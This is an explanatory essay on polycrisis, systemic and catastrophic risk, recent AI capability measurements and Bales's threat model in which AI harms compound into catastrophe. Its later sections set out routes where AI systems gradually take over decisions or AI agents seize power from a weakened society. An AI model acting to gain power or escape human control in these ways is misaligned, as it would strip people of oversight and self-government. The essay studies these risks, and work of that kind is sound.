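# Polycrisis, metacrisis and advanced AI: can collective wisdom keep pace with technology?

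## Crisis, catastrophic risk and the state of AI

Writers on global risk use the terms "polycrisis" and "metacrisis" to discuss whether humanity's ability to make good decisions together is growing fast enough to handle what artificial intelligence makes possible. A polycrisis is a set of crises in several global systems that are causally linked and so do more harm together than they would separately. The term draws attention to how AI affects a world already in trouble. "Metacrisis" means a supposed common cause, structural or cultural, that keeps producing many crises. This raises the possibility that the rush to build AI and the failure to govern it have the same cause.

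A group's ability to choose good long-term aims and restrain itself accordingly is often called collective wisdom. The vocabulary of risk used alongside this term comes from fields that have little contact with each other. Some researchers study how trouble spreads through connected systems, while others study worst cases such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced AI. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) describes the connections between these bodies of work as limited and tries to join them. Public discussion borrows terms from both and blurs their meanings. *Polycrisis, Metacrisis, Systemic Risk*, a field guide from July 2026, complains that speakers at events on humanity's predicament seldom define these terms.

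### One bank failure, four labels

Polycrisis researchers define a *crisis* as a sudden event or series of events that significantly harms the wellbeing of a large number of people in a fairly short time. Suppose Bank A makes bad property loans and cannot pay its debts. Its shareholders lose their money and some of its staff lose their jobs, but this bankruptcy is not yet a crisis. It becomes one if it harms enough people, for example because savers cannot withdraw money, employers miss payroll and firms close.

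This definition is narrower than the everyday meaning of "crisis". Slavery harmed millions of people for centuries but was not a crisis in this sense, because it was stable. A disaster that people expect, even with good reason, does not count either, so an AI takeover is a risk and would become a crisis only once it began.

*Systemic risk* is the risk that a failure in one part of a connected system spreads and disables the whole. It exists before anything has gone wrong. For example, Bank B has assets of 100 and debts of 95, which leaves a cushion of 5. It has lent 3 to Bank A. When it writes off that loan, its assets fall to 97 and its cushion to 2. If its regulator requires a cushion of 5% of assets, Bank B must either raise new capital, which is hard in a panic, or shrink its assets to 40, which means selling 57 because of a loss of 3. If several banks sell the same bonds in the same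 week, the price drops. This reduces the cushion of Bank C, which holds those bonds but never lent to Bank A.

Lending between banks ordinarily lets a bank that is short of cash borrow from one with cash to spare, but it also allows one bank's failure to bring down others. *Polycrisis, Metacrisis, Systemic Risk* illustrates this with an image from Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, in which a hundred ladders leaning against a wall are tied together. Each ladder is steadier, but if one does fall, it drags down the rest. Examining the ladders, or the banks, one at a time will not reveal this risk. Arnscheidt and colleagues make the same point by contrast with a jet engine, which is intricate but still predictable from its parts. A banking system is not predictable in this way, because so much of what it does comes from how its parts respond to one another.

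The financial crisis of 2008 was sudden, but the systemic risk had been building for years. The collapse of Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, set off a cascade of defaults. Central banks halted the cascade by rescuing large commercial banks and injecting money into national economies.

*Global catastrophic risk* is the risk of an event severe enough to overwhelm civilisation's capacity to cope. Arnscheidt and colleagues define it as the risk of a catastrophic loss of life and well-being on a global scale, and suggest the death of 10% of the people now alive, or more than 800 million, as a rough benchmark. The panic of 2008 came nowhere near that level, and a bank failure could reach it only by disrupting other systems. For example, trade credit might dry up worldwide and not recover, shippers stop loading grain, importing countries run out of food and their governments start to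 fight. Each step is conceivable, but none would follow automatically from the last. The risk of the whole sequence, starting with the bank failure, would be a global catastrophic risk.

How far the sequence ran would depend heavily on factors unrelated to banking, such as grain reserves. Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that early work on catastrophic risk tended to equate risk with the hazard (the asteroid, the warming) and neglected vulnerability, meaning how the world responds when a hazard strikes. In their view, the interconnected human system mediates almost all global catastrophic risk, except for exotic physics such as a collapse of the vacuum. This is a strong reason for anyone worried about AI to study the society around it as well as the technology.

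The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines an *existential catastrophe* as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would do that, and so would an unrecoverable collapse or permanent oppression. The loss must be permanent, so the 2008 panic doesn't qualify, since economies recovered, if weakly. Even a famine that killed a tenth of humanity wouldn't qualify if the survivors could rebuild. A worldwide tyranny with no way out would qualify even if it killed relatively few people, although it would no longer be a crisis once it had become stable.

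Ord's definition depends on a view about what humanity's potential is and which losses of it are as bad as extinction. Arnscheidt and colleagues avoid the term "existential risk" because defining it requires value judgements. They prefer to speak of extinction and collapse. Those terms work well enough for volcanoes but less well for AI, where one of the feared outcomes is a lasting concentration of power in which most people stay alive.

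### Feedback loops, tipping points and threat models

A *feedback loop* exists when the state of a system affects its own later state. For example, a thermostat turns the heating on when a room cools and off when it warms. Engineers call this negative feedback because each change produces a push in the opposite direction. Positive feedback amplifies a change. If a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker, it picks up a faint hum, the amplifier makes the hum louder, and the microphone picks up the louder hum, so that within a second or two the sound is painfully loud.

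Feedback is positive when a change causes more of the same change. The forced sales at Bank B are an example, since sales lower prices, lower prices thin the capital cushions, and thin cushions force more sales. Negative feedback counteracts a change. Deposit insurance works this way, because savers who trust the state to repay them have no reason to join the queue outside the bank, so the queue stays short. Negative feedback can also hold a bad state in place, as when a large organisation resists reform.

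A *tipping point* is a threshold at which a small change has a large, abrupt effect that keeps itself going and is hard to reverse. A canoe that leans a little to one side rights itself, but at some point one more inch of lean rolls it over, and getting it upright again from the water takes far more effort than that inch did. Negative feedback dominates up to the threshold, after which positive feedback takes over. Whether whole societies tip this way is less certain. Arnscheidt and colleagues use the idea but refer readers to a 2023 critique by Milkoreit of its use in social contexts.

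A *threat model* is a systematic account of one mechanism by which a harm could come about. A householder worried about burglary might describe a stranger who comes at night for small valuables, gets in through the kitchen window and leaves by the back door. Each step suggests a remedy, such as a window lock. Fire needs a separate threat model, because the same lock may kill someone by blocking their escape. A threat model for AI might describe a criminal who asks an AI model to find a flaw in hospital software, then locks the patient records until the hospital pays. Readers can then ask at which step to intervene. The claim that "AI will make the polycrisis worse" would need to spell out such steps to become a threat model.

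### AI in late 2026

AI has improved fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check. The best-known measure of this progress comes from METR, a research group in Berkeley, California. Its *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR (2026), in a revision of its estimates called Time Horizon 1.1, put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes. In May 2026 the group added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Newer models now lead the rankings, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports a top score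 of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard. AI does less well at ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried the two models in its title and four others on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

METR's figures are easy to misread, so the method deserves some detail. The group pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do a set of self-contained tasks as fast as they can, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It then runs each AI model on the same tasks, six times each, and fits a curve for the chance of success against task length. If *t* is the human time and *h* the horizon, the curve has the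 form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half.

A 16-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that would take a person 16 hours, not to how long the model works alone. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length and does not apply to each one. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours METR found that it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at around a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human in the comparison is also new to the problem, like a freelancer on the first morning rather than a colleague who knows the code.

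The rise from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours is a factor of about 270, or eight doublings in roughly three years. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found a doubling about every seven months since 2019 and suggested that the pace may have increased since 2024. The newer figures support a faster pace, with two qualifications. First, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is thus much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. About three of the eight doublings lie in the easier range, below 30 minutes. Second, there are too few hard tasks at the top of the scale. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*,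 notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 came with a confidence interval from 5 hours to 66.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the group added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but judgement is weaker. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Collective decisions mostly depend on this kind of judgement, since no program can check whether a treaty was wise. Rapid progress in coding is therefore poor evidence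 that AI will soon help governments make better decisions.

AI performance inside the companies is similarly uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. The rate was 79% for monitoring a training run and 25% for writing code to serve models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam, a critic of fast forecasts, instead requires 80% reliability and gets far shorter task times: about 9 minutes for real tasks at Google and, after an adjustment in the AI's favour, 16 minutes at OpenAI, compared with 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's test. Part of that gap comes from how task length is defined, because an expert in a field may finish one of METR's tasks up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. Naam thinks the gap is too wide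 for that to explain it, and Hong's result points the same way.

AI researchers worry most about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the making of better AI. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic looking for it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that they estimated the benchmark scores of the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that they attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI. They ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Mother Jones' *The AI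 safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is among the most alarmed, as telling readers that the debate needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

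## Polycrisis: where the idea comes from and how it is supposed to work

### From Paris to Davos

Edgar Morin, a French theorist of complexity, and Anne Brigitte Kern coined the word "polycrisis" in *Terre-Patrie* (1993), though scholars often date it to the English edition of 1999. Morin and Kern argued that humanity faced many vital problems rather than one, and that what mattered most was the "complex intersolidarity" among them, meaning roughly that the problems are interdependent. Raj Patel's essay *Polycrisis* (January 2026) traces this thinking to the French student protests of 1968 and the environmental movement that followed. *Characterizing the Global Polycrisis* (Rakowski, Schaan and colleagues, 2025) points to another precursor, a list of 49 problems facing humanity that Club of Rome scientists published in 1970. The list included inequality and war, but climate change, which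 now heads most such lists, was still absent from the Club's work in 1972.

Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the European Commission, took up the word in 2016. He told a congress of French mayors that terrorism was one of several crises Europe faced at once. In a speech in English soon afterwards, he named security threats, refugees and Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union, and said that they "feed each other". Juncker kept the idea that crises worsen each other but left out the ecology. He also thought a polycrisis could end, and later claimed, according to the news site Quartz, that Europe had "surely turned the page" on it.

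In his Financial Times column *Welcome to the world of the polycrisis*, the economic historian Adam Tooze (2022) brought ecology back into the idea. He wrote that a problem becomes a crisis when it challenges people's ability to cope, and that in a polycrisis very different shocks interact so that the whole is more overwhelming than the sum of the parts. His example was the fall of a British government that autumn after a panic in the bond market. He granted that this was textbook market discipline, but said investors were nervous because the state had taken on a huge bill for energy subsidies and the Bank of England was about to unwind its holdings of bonds bought during the pandemic. He also argued that in the 1970s people could still blame their worries on a single cause, such as late capitalism or too little growth, and so imagine a single cure, but that by 2022 neither was plausible.

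Three months later the word was in wide use at Davos, the Swiss resort where politicians and executives meet each January. The host, the World Economic Forum (2023), warned in its Global Risks Report of crises that interact so that "the overall impact far exceeds the sum of each part". This is close to Tooze's definition, but the Forum's report covered risks, including future ones, while Juncker and Tooze had been describing trouble already under way. Publicity blurred the meaning further. Aeon's *The case for polycrisis as a keyword of our interconnected times* lists headlines the Forum used to advertise the report, including "Welcome to the Age of the Polycrisis". A sceptical newsletter writer had already wondered, in Unpopular Front's *Have you heard about "the polycrisis," yet?*, whether the word was just a fancy way to say "lotta stuff going on!"

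### The stress-trigger-crisis model

Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Global polycrisis*, more or less accept that complaint. They call the word a buzzword with little content and try to give it more substance. They define a global polycrisis as "the causal entanglement of crises in multiple global systems" that significantly degrades humanity's prospects.

The word "causal" excludes crises that coincide by chance. Collins Dictionary defines a polycrisis as several catastrophic events at the same time, so an earthquake in Chile and a simultaneous bank run in Norway would qualify under its definition. The crises must also be actual, which distinguishes a polycrisis from systemic risk. Lawrence and colleagues do not count the Cuban Missile Crisis as a crisis, because the nuclear war it threatened did not happen.

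"Multiple" technically means two or more, though Lawrence and colleagues think analysts can handle two systems without a special concept. The difficulty grows quickly as more systems are added. They divide the world into eight global systems, which make 28 pairs. Influence can run either way within a pair, so there are 56 possible direct links, not counting indirect chains. They do not claim that every crisis is connected to every other, and they allow that separate polycrises could occur at the same time. They do not specify how much harm the word "significantly" requires.

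The model begins with one system, which it compares to a marble in a bowl on a moving train. Small jolts push the marble up the side, and the slope brings it back, which is negative feedback. *Stresses* are slow processes that make the bowl shallower, such as growing debt, inequality or a warming climate. A *trigger* is a fast event that jolts the bowl, such as a price spike, an uprising or a large bankruptcy. A jolt that lifts the marble 3 centimetres won't throw it out of a bowl 5 centimetres deep, but it will once years of stress have reduced the depth to 2 centimetres.

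The crisis is the period when the marble is rolling loose. It ends when the marble drops back into the old bowl or settles in another. If the old bowl is still shallow, another crisis is likely. A new bowl may be deep but harmful, such as a stable order of poverty and repression. On this account, the world economy settled into a new equilibrium after the panic of 2008, with weak demand, slow growth and very low interest rates, which lasted until the pandemic.

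Lawrence and colleagues write the relation as stress *multiplied by* trigger, to show that a crisis needs both and that the trigger magnifies the effect of the stress. The multiplication sign is only a shorthand, since they offer no way to measure the height of the rim in a real economy. The model still suggests watching stresses, which build slowly and visibly, rather than triggers, which are mostly local and hard to predict. Lawrence has since studied stresses in a report for the Global Risk Institute, *Global Systemic Stresses* (Lawrence, Shipman and Collins, 2025).

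To get from one crisis to a polycrisis, the model needs links between systems. Lawrence and colleagues take three from ecology, where Rocha and others had compared thirty kinds of abrupt change in ecosystems:

- *Common stresses* weaken several systems at once. An ageing population, for instance, fills hospitals and shrinks the workforce.
- *Domino effects* occur when a crisis in one system adds to the stresses in another or sets off a trigger there.
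- *Inter-systemic feedbacks* are loops, in which trouble in one system worsens trouble in another and the effect comes back round.

They add the possibility of a common trigger, a single event that jolts several bowls together.

### The pandemic, the war and the price of bread

The years 2020 to 2023 are the standard example, and all three pathways show up in them.

One common stress was dependence on fossil fuels. They power nearly all long-distance transport, and makers of fertiliser, steel and cement still rely on them, so a shortage of oil or gas strains freight, farming and industry together. The food system had its own weakness, because the world had come to rely on a few staple grains from a few large exporters. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and the sanctions that followed were a common trigger for crises in both energy and food.

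Governments spent heavily during the pandemic to support households and firms, and that spending helped set off inflation. War then raised energy prices, which raised fertiliser prices and, in turn, food prices. Alexander and others (2023), cited by Arnscheidt and colleagues, found that high energy and fertiliser prices raised food prices and harmed health more than the loss of grain exports from Ukraine and Russia did. Poor countries with large debts had little capacity to absorb these increases. *The Polycrisis* (Mackenzie and Sahay, 2022) opens with Sri Lanka, where a debt crisis had made food and fuel unavailable or exorbitantly expensive, and crowds were protesting against the president.

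The export bans of those years show how feedback works. When food prices jump, a government that fears unrest may ban food exports to protect its own citizens. Less grain then reaches the world market, which usually pushes prices up further and leads more governments to impose bans. The pandemic created another feedback loop by overwhelming healthcare systems, which made them worse at containing it.

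Lawrence and colleagues drew these connections as a map, in which many arrows lead to inflation and many start from the pandemic. A finance minister could use such a map, at least to see that a central bank fighting inflation is dealing with the result of several other crises.

The example is weaker than it looks in two places. The largest single event in it, the invasion, was a decision taken in Moscow, and nothing in the model shows that the pandemic brought it about. To that extent the coincidence of war and disease was bad luck after all, although what the two did to each other afterwards was not. The other weak point is the claim that the whole was worse than the sum of its parts. Write *H* for harm. The extra harm due to entanglement is

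E = H(pandemic and war) − H(pandemic alone) − H(war alone)

If the pandemic alone would have done 10 units of harm and the war alone 6, and together they did 20, then *E* is 4. But only the 20 can be observed. The other two numbers describe situations that never occurred, so someone would have to estimate them with a model.

### What researchers have measured

Hardly anyone has built such a model. Rakowski and colleagues tried to find everything scholars had written about the global polycrisis under any name. They began with 102 publications that used the word, collected 41 synonyms from them, such as "multiple crises" and "converging crises", and searched again in June 2024, finding 2,299 publications. They kept those that dealt with the whole world, covered at least three crises and analysed the components or drivers. A separate search of 4,100 book titles added ten books, bringing the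 total to 59 works, three quarters of them from 2022 or later.

The 59 works agree fairly well on what a polycrisis is. Twenty-two define or describe it, and 14 of those mention entanglement. Most of the 59 include climate change (51) and some crisis of human health (41). They agree much less on how the crises affect one another. Many simply list the crises. A handful map the connections, and only one uses a model that simulates them.

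Thirty works name drivers, most often the prevailing economic system. Rakowski and colleagues report that most of these works rely on their authors' own interpretations rather than systematic analysis, so they could not say which drivers matter more. *Polycrisis, Metacrisis, Systemic Risk* calls many of the drivers "asserted rather than analysed", which is the field guide's own wording but a fair summary. The proposed remedies have the same weakness. Thirty-two works suggest interventions, but only 11 discuss who might carry them out, and only five consider whether a remedy for one crisis might aggravate another, even though this literature is about crises that aggravate one another.

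The review acknowledges some limits, chiefly that sorting drivers into categories is subjective and that it left out reports and web pages. It found almost no fundamental criticism of the concept, but this offers limited reassurance because it searched for works that analyse the polycrisis, while the critics mostly wrote newspaper columns and newsletters. The review also goes beyond its evidence when it concludes that it is "now evident" that global crises reinforce each other, since it earlier describes their entanglement as widely agreed upon and rarely investigated.

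### Is it real, and is it new?

At Davos in 2023, the historian Niall Ferguson dismissed the polycrisis as just history happening. On this view, war, plague and hunger have always occurred together, and nobody needed a new word for it. The newsletter *polycrisis past and persistent* reported that the word was absent from the World Economic Forum's next annual report and attributed this to Ferguson. Tooze, in *On deglobalisation and polycrisis*, replied that the remark begs the question, because Ferguson had not explained what he meant by "history".

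Lawrence and colleagues have a better answer. They accept that polycrises have happened before, and count the oil shocks of the 1970s and the financial crisis of 2008 among them. Scholars have also used a forerunner of their model to explain the collapse of Bronze Age kingdoms around the Mediterranean. But they argue that the world is now more densely connected and the state of the planet has worsened. Air freight grew sixfold between 1980 and 2020, and container traffic has more than tripled since 2000. Earth's lower atmosphere warmed by about 0.18°C per decade from 1970 to 2010, and they cite a forecast of 0.27°C per decade for 2010 to 2040. Ferguson is right that entangled crises are an old kind of event, but that leaves open whether they have become more dangerous. Trade figures alone don't settle this, because the same connections let a country buy grain from elsewhere when its harvest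 fails.

The economist Noah Smith presses that last point, arguing that shocks can offset as well as amplify one another. For example, a recession that follows one shock lowers demand for fuel and so eases an energy shortage caused by another. In the notation above, *E* can be negative. Rakowski and colleagues give a real example in the sharp but temporary fall in greenhouse gas emissions during the pandemic. Lawrence and colleagues accept that one crisis sometimes dampens another, but reply that the danger lies in amplifying loops, which can overwhelm safeguards before anyone reacts.

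That is a reason to worry about amplifying loops, but it is not evidence that they outnumber the dampening ones. The definition makes the bias hard to notice. It covers only entanglement that makes things worse, and there is no term for entanglement that helps, so a researcher who looks for polycrises will always find amplification. The World Economic Forum's maps of connected risks don't resolve this. Lawrence and colleagues point out that the lines on the maps connect risks that survey respondents expect to occur together. They show neither causes nor cases where one risk makes another less likely. Smith's objection remains open until someone estimates both kinds of link for the same period.

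Critics on the left complain instead that talk of many tangled crises lets people avoid naming capitalism, or the powerful, as the cause. Patel keeps the word "polycrisis" but names capitalism as the cause, borrowing from the sociologist Giovanni Arrighi, who saw a repeating pattern in the Genoese, Dutch, British and American periods of economic leadership. In each period, manufacturers and merchants lead at first, financiers take over after a "signal crisis", and the period ends in a "terminal crisis" of debt and war. Patel places the American signal crisis in the 1960s and 1970s and suggests that the terminal one began in 2008. He argues that this time it coincides with the exhaustion of the ecosystems that capitalism has been turning into money for five centuries.

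This charge may have some force against Davos, but it fails against the scholars. At least 11 of the 59 works that Rakowski and colleagues reviewed take an anticapitalist, antiglobalist or Marxist line, and none takes a clearly libertarian or pro-capitalist one. Lawrence and colleagues themselves blame neoliberal policy for removing safeguards in pursuit of efficiency. The concept allows capitalism to be one stress among several, and Patel does not show enough to establish that it is the only one. Capitalism was also present in calm decades, so his account depends on Arrighi's cycle to explain the timing, and that cycle rests on four cases, the last of them unfinished. In the World Economic Forum's *If this is a 'rupture' can the past help us see what comes next?* (2026), Ferguson said, "I don't think there are cycles in history."

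Tooze, who made the word famous, has questioned it himself. In September 2025 he asked in the Financial Times why markets had stayed "eerily calm" if everything was going wrong. In *Polycrisis revisited*, the newsletter that went with the column, he wrote that the word "no longer seems so apt" as a description of the general situation, though he thought it still fitted particular places, such as poor states at war. His main reason was that "crisis", which began as a Greek medical term for the turning point of a fever, suggests a blind natural force rather than a deliberate act. If someone stabs you in the heart, he wrote, "that isn't a crisis. It is murder." He saw the same kind of intention in Israel's destruction of Gaza and Donald Trump's attack on the independence of the Federal Reserve, America's central bank.

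He also said that the people who see the world as a sick body are managers and technocrats, himself included, who think it needs a doctor. He admitted that they would find a big sell-off in the bond market almost a relief, since they could go back to discussing fiscal balances.

Patel replies that every murder has means, motive and opportunity, and that all three are present in the world today. He attributes the calm to a boom in AI shares offsetting a collapse in the rest of the economy. That collapse is doubtful, since unemployment in the OECD's mostly rich member countries was below 5% in 2025, close to a record low.

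Tooze's point about intention, however, would also rule out the invasion of Ukraine, which was as deliberate as anything in 2025 and which he included in the polycrisis of 2022. In the stress-trigger-crisis model, a trigger can be somebody's choice even if nobody planned its consequences, such as a fertiliser shortage in countries that had no part in the war. The calm markets are harder to explain. A defender can say that stresses are building while the system still looks stable, and that may be true, but a theory that treats both panic and calm as signs of trouble can't be tested without an independent measure of stress. The term has meanwhile become less fashionable. The World Economic Forum reported that the description of the moment that seemed to resonate most at Davos in January 2026 was "rupture", the word used by Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister.

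### From polycrisis to global catastrophe

The years 2020 to 2023 were bad, but they fell far short of a global catastrophe. To explain what a catastrophe would require, Arnscheidt and colleagues add amplification and latent risk to hazard and vulnerability. *Amplification* is the process by which a hazard does far more damage than its direct impact. In March 2021, for example, a single container ship, the Ever Given, ran aground in the Suez Canal and cost billions of dollars in lost trade. On a far larger scale, smoke from a nuclear war could cool the planet and starve people in countries that were not attacked. *Latent risk* is risk that stays dormant until conditions change. For instance, if governments cooled the Earth by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, stopping the spraying would make temperatures rise sharply.

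The two frameworks fit together fairly easily. A stress in Lawrence's model is roughly a growing vulnerability, a trigger is roughly a hazard, and the three pathways are ways in which amplification can happen. Arnscheidt and colleagues recommend using the model this way. They admit that the usual picture of risk, in which a hazard strikes with some probability, works poorly when hazards set each other off or develop slowly. They still use the language of risk because people who want to prevent the worst case need to be able to discuss it beforehand.

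They also give three reasons why the system keeps getting more fragile. Its parts are increasingly connected. It is losing variety, as when farmers everywhere plant the same few crops, which raises yields until one of those crops fails. It also relies on technology that no single person understands, in place of older methods that people have forgotten. Each of these changes raises productivity in ordinary years but makes the worst years worse.

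The field guide credits Arnscheidt and colleagues with the phrase "risk-creating actors" for those who profit from creating risk, but their own terms are more exact. *Hazard-creating actors* produce the danger itself. Seventy-eight companies and state bodies account for more than 70% of all the carbon dioxide that humans have emitted, nine states hold nuclear weapons, and a handful of companies lead in AI. *Vulnerability-creating actors* make everyone less able to withstand shocks, for example by cutting spare capacity to save money. A regulator would need different rules for each group, such as limits on what a company may build for the first and compulsory reserves for the second. Arnscheidt and colleagues add that most of these actors are responding to incentives that governments have failed to change, so replacing the people in charge would not be enough.

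This brings in people who could act differently, whom the polycrisis literature mostly leaves out. It also exposes a gap in research on how crises spread, which has concentrated on climate change. Arnscheidt and colleagues find little in that research about nuclear weapons, pandemics or advanced AI, although the philosopher Adam Bales has since applied the idea of polycrisis to AI.

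## How interacting harms from AI could become a catastrophe

The financier George Soros claimed in 2023 that AI was the main source of the polycrisis. In that form the claim is hard to test because it includes no mechanism. Bales (2025) tries to supply one in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*. He argues that AI could cause several separate harms, that these could make one another much worse, and that the result could be an existential catastrophe in Toby Ord's sense. He does not say that this will happen, or even that it is more likely than not. He compares his approach to that of NASA, which studies how a space mission could fail without first proving that it will.

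### Three assumptions and three claims

Bales makes three assumptions about the coming decades, and he does not argue for them.

- *Power stays spread out.* Many governments, companies and other human institutions hold power, and no single actor can defy the united opposition of the rest. America after the Cold War was very powerful but still within this limit.
- *People can follow the pace of change.* AI speeds up change and people suffer because they adapt too slowly, but they can still engage with events, at least with the help of AI tools and more agile institutions. This excludes upheavals that take weeks, days or hours.
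- *No AI agent is insatiable.* Agents become common, such as drones that pursue a target or an AI chief executive. None of them resembles the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary machine that conquers the world to get material for paperclips.

He also assumes that AI becomes much more capable and spreads through the economy, the armed forces and research. The three restrictions exclude the most familiar stories of AI disaster, in which one machine or one government suddenly becomes unstoppable. Any remaining catastrophe has to develop from a world fairly like the present one.

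His first claim, HARMS, is that AI will do several distinct kinds of damage. Four come from misuse: cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation and weapons, especially biological ones. Accidents are a fifth. The other two are systemic, meaning they emerge from many people's actions rather than a single event: lower wages with higher unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. The claim can hold even if not all seven happen. To give a sense of scale, he cites WannaCry, a cyberattack that cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million without using modern AI.

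The second claim, INTERACTION, is that the harms do much more damage together than they would separately, so the extra harm from entanglement (*E* in the pandemic and war example) must be large. Because the future is uncertain, Bales uses expected harm, which weights each outcome by its probability.

CATASTROPHE, the third claim, is that the total is big enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

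### Four ways to weaken a society

Seven harms make 21 pairs, and Bales mentions only a few. Cyberattacks, for example, might make it harder to keep the recipe for a new weapon secret. His main argument is that some harms reduce a society's ability to deal with problems of any kind, and so make all the other harms worse at once.

Unemployment and inequality might break the social contract. Here he draws on Peter Turchin, who studies the dynamics of past societies, and on the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. As inequality grows, more people try to join the elite, partly to escape relative poverty and partly for power, but there are too few places. Those who miss out turn against the elite and find followers among others alienated by inequality. The result can be years of unrest or a coup attempt, either of which leaves the government less able to act.

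Each harm also uses up resources needed to deal with others. At the peaks of the Covid pandemic, Britain's health system had little capacity left for anything else. A long series of disasters may wear down people's willingness to respond, an effect researchers call disaster fatigue.

The rich have the most power to fix these problems, but they might not help, because money protects them. An accident that closes a public hospital matters less to someone who can pay for a private one, and riots matter less to someone who lives in a gated community.

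Lastly, disinformation might make a society less well informed, as people come to believe false things and distrust true ones. Meanwhile, AI changes the world so quickly that even careful people struggle to keep up. If the public cannot agree on what is going wrong, it is unlikely to agree on a remedy.

The support for these four is uneven. Covid is a well-documented case of exhausted capacity, but it ended. The point about elites relies on Jared Diamond's argument that insulated rulers contributed to past collapses, and it probably fits some harms much better than others. Wealth protects people from falling wages but does little against an engineered virus, so the rich have their own reasons to want biological weapons controlled.

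### Three routes to the end

Bales drops his assumptions for the final step, because they need to hold only at the start of the scenario.

The first route is extreme concentration of power. A few people, companies or countries have the best AI and collect most of the gains. Autonomous weapons and surveillance help autocrats stay in power, and a divided public can't even organise an effective antitrust policy. The world might end up under totalitarian states, giant corporations or two or three superpowers.

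On the second route, companies and governments gradually hand decisions to AI, without anyone seizing power, because those that refuse lose out to competitors that don't. Eventually, AI systems make most of the choices that shape society. This could go badly even if every system worked as intended. Systems that serve rival groups might waste resources fighting each other. They might also be very good at improving what is easy to measure, such as GDP, which a heavily polluting industrial policy can raise without improving people's lives. Human institutions already pursue bad targets, but AI would pursue them more effectively and on a larger scale, and human preferences would have less influence on society.

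The third route is the familiar scenario of AI agents taking over. The usual argument requires machines that are extremely capable and extremely inclined to seek power, and sceptics doubt both. Bales replies that a polycrisis lowers the requirements. Where a few actors hold most of the power, a single strike can capture a lot of it. He mentions a theory that the Spanish conquered parts of South America more easily than North America for this reason. A weakened society is also slower to notice the danger. He acknowledges that none of this is an independent reason to expect a takeover. He says a polycrisis might make people warier of AI, but he doubts that the extra caution would make up for the lost capacity. He offers no evidence for this doubt.

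### One chain, from office work to dictatorship

The links that Bales describes could combine as follows in an imaginary democracy. Firms start to use AI for most junior office work. Pay for that work falls while shareholders do well. Graduates can't get the careers they trained for, and some of them lead movements against the people who have such careers. These movements are receptive to disinformation. Strikes and riots cut output, so more people lose their jobs and become angry, which leads to more unrest.

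Then a small group uses AI to attack the power grid. The government spends its spare money and attention on repairs but still cannot keep the electricity on. The rich have generators and guards, so they take little interest in the problem. Eventually a faction seizes control with wide support because it promises order. Unlike earlier juntas, it has AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, so nobody can overthrow it.

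Bales mentions this reversal, from a weak state to a strong one, only in a footnote, but his model requires it. The interactions he describes depend on governments losing capacity, but the dictatorships would need a lot of it.

This scenario has about six steps: wages fall, those who lose out revolt, the state weakens, an attack exhausts it, a coup succeeds, and the new regime becomes permanent. If each step had a 70% chance of following from the ones before, the whole chain would have about a 12% chance (0.7⁶), so a scenario can be unlikely even when each of its steps is likely. The 70% is invented for illustration, and other chains could lead to the same outcome, so 12% is not an estimate of the risk.

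The last step is the hardest to believe. The regime, or others like it, would have to take hold nearly everywhere and last. Past dictatorships needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, any of whom could desert or rebel.

### Losing control while things go well

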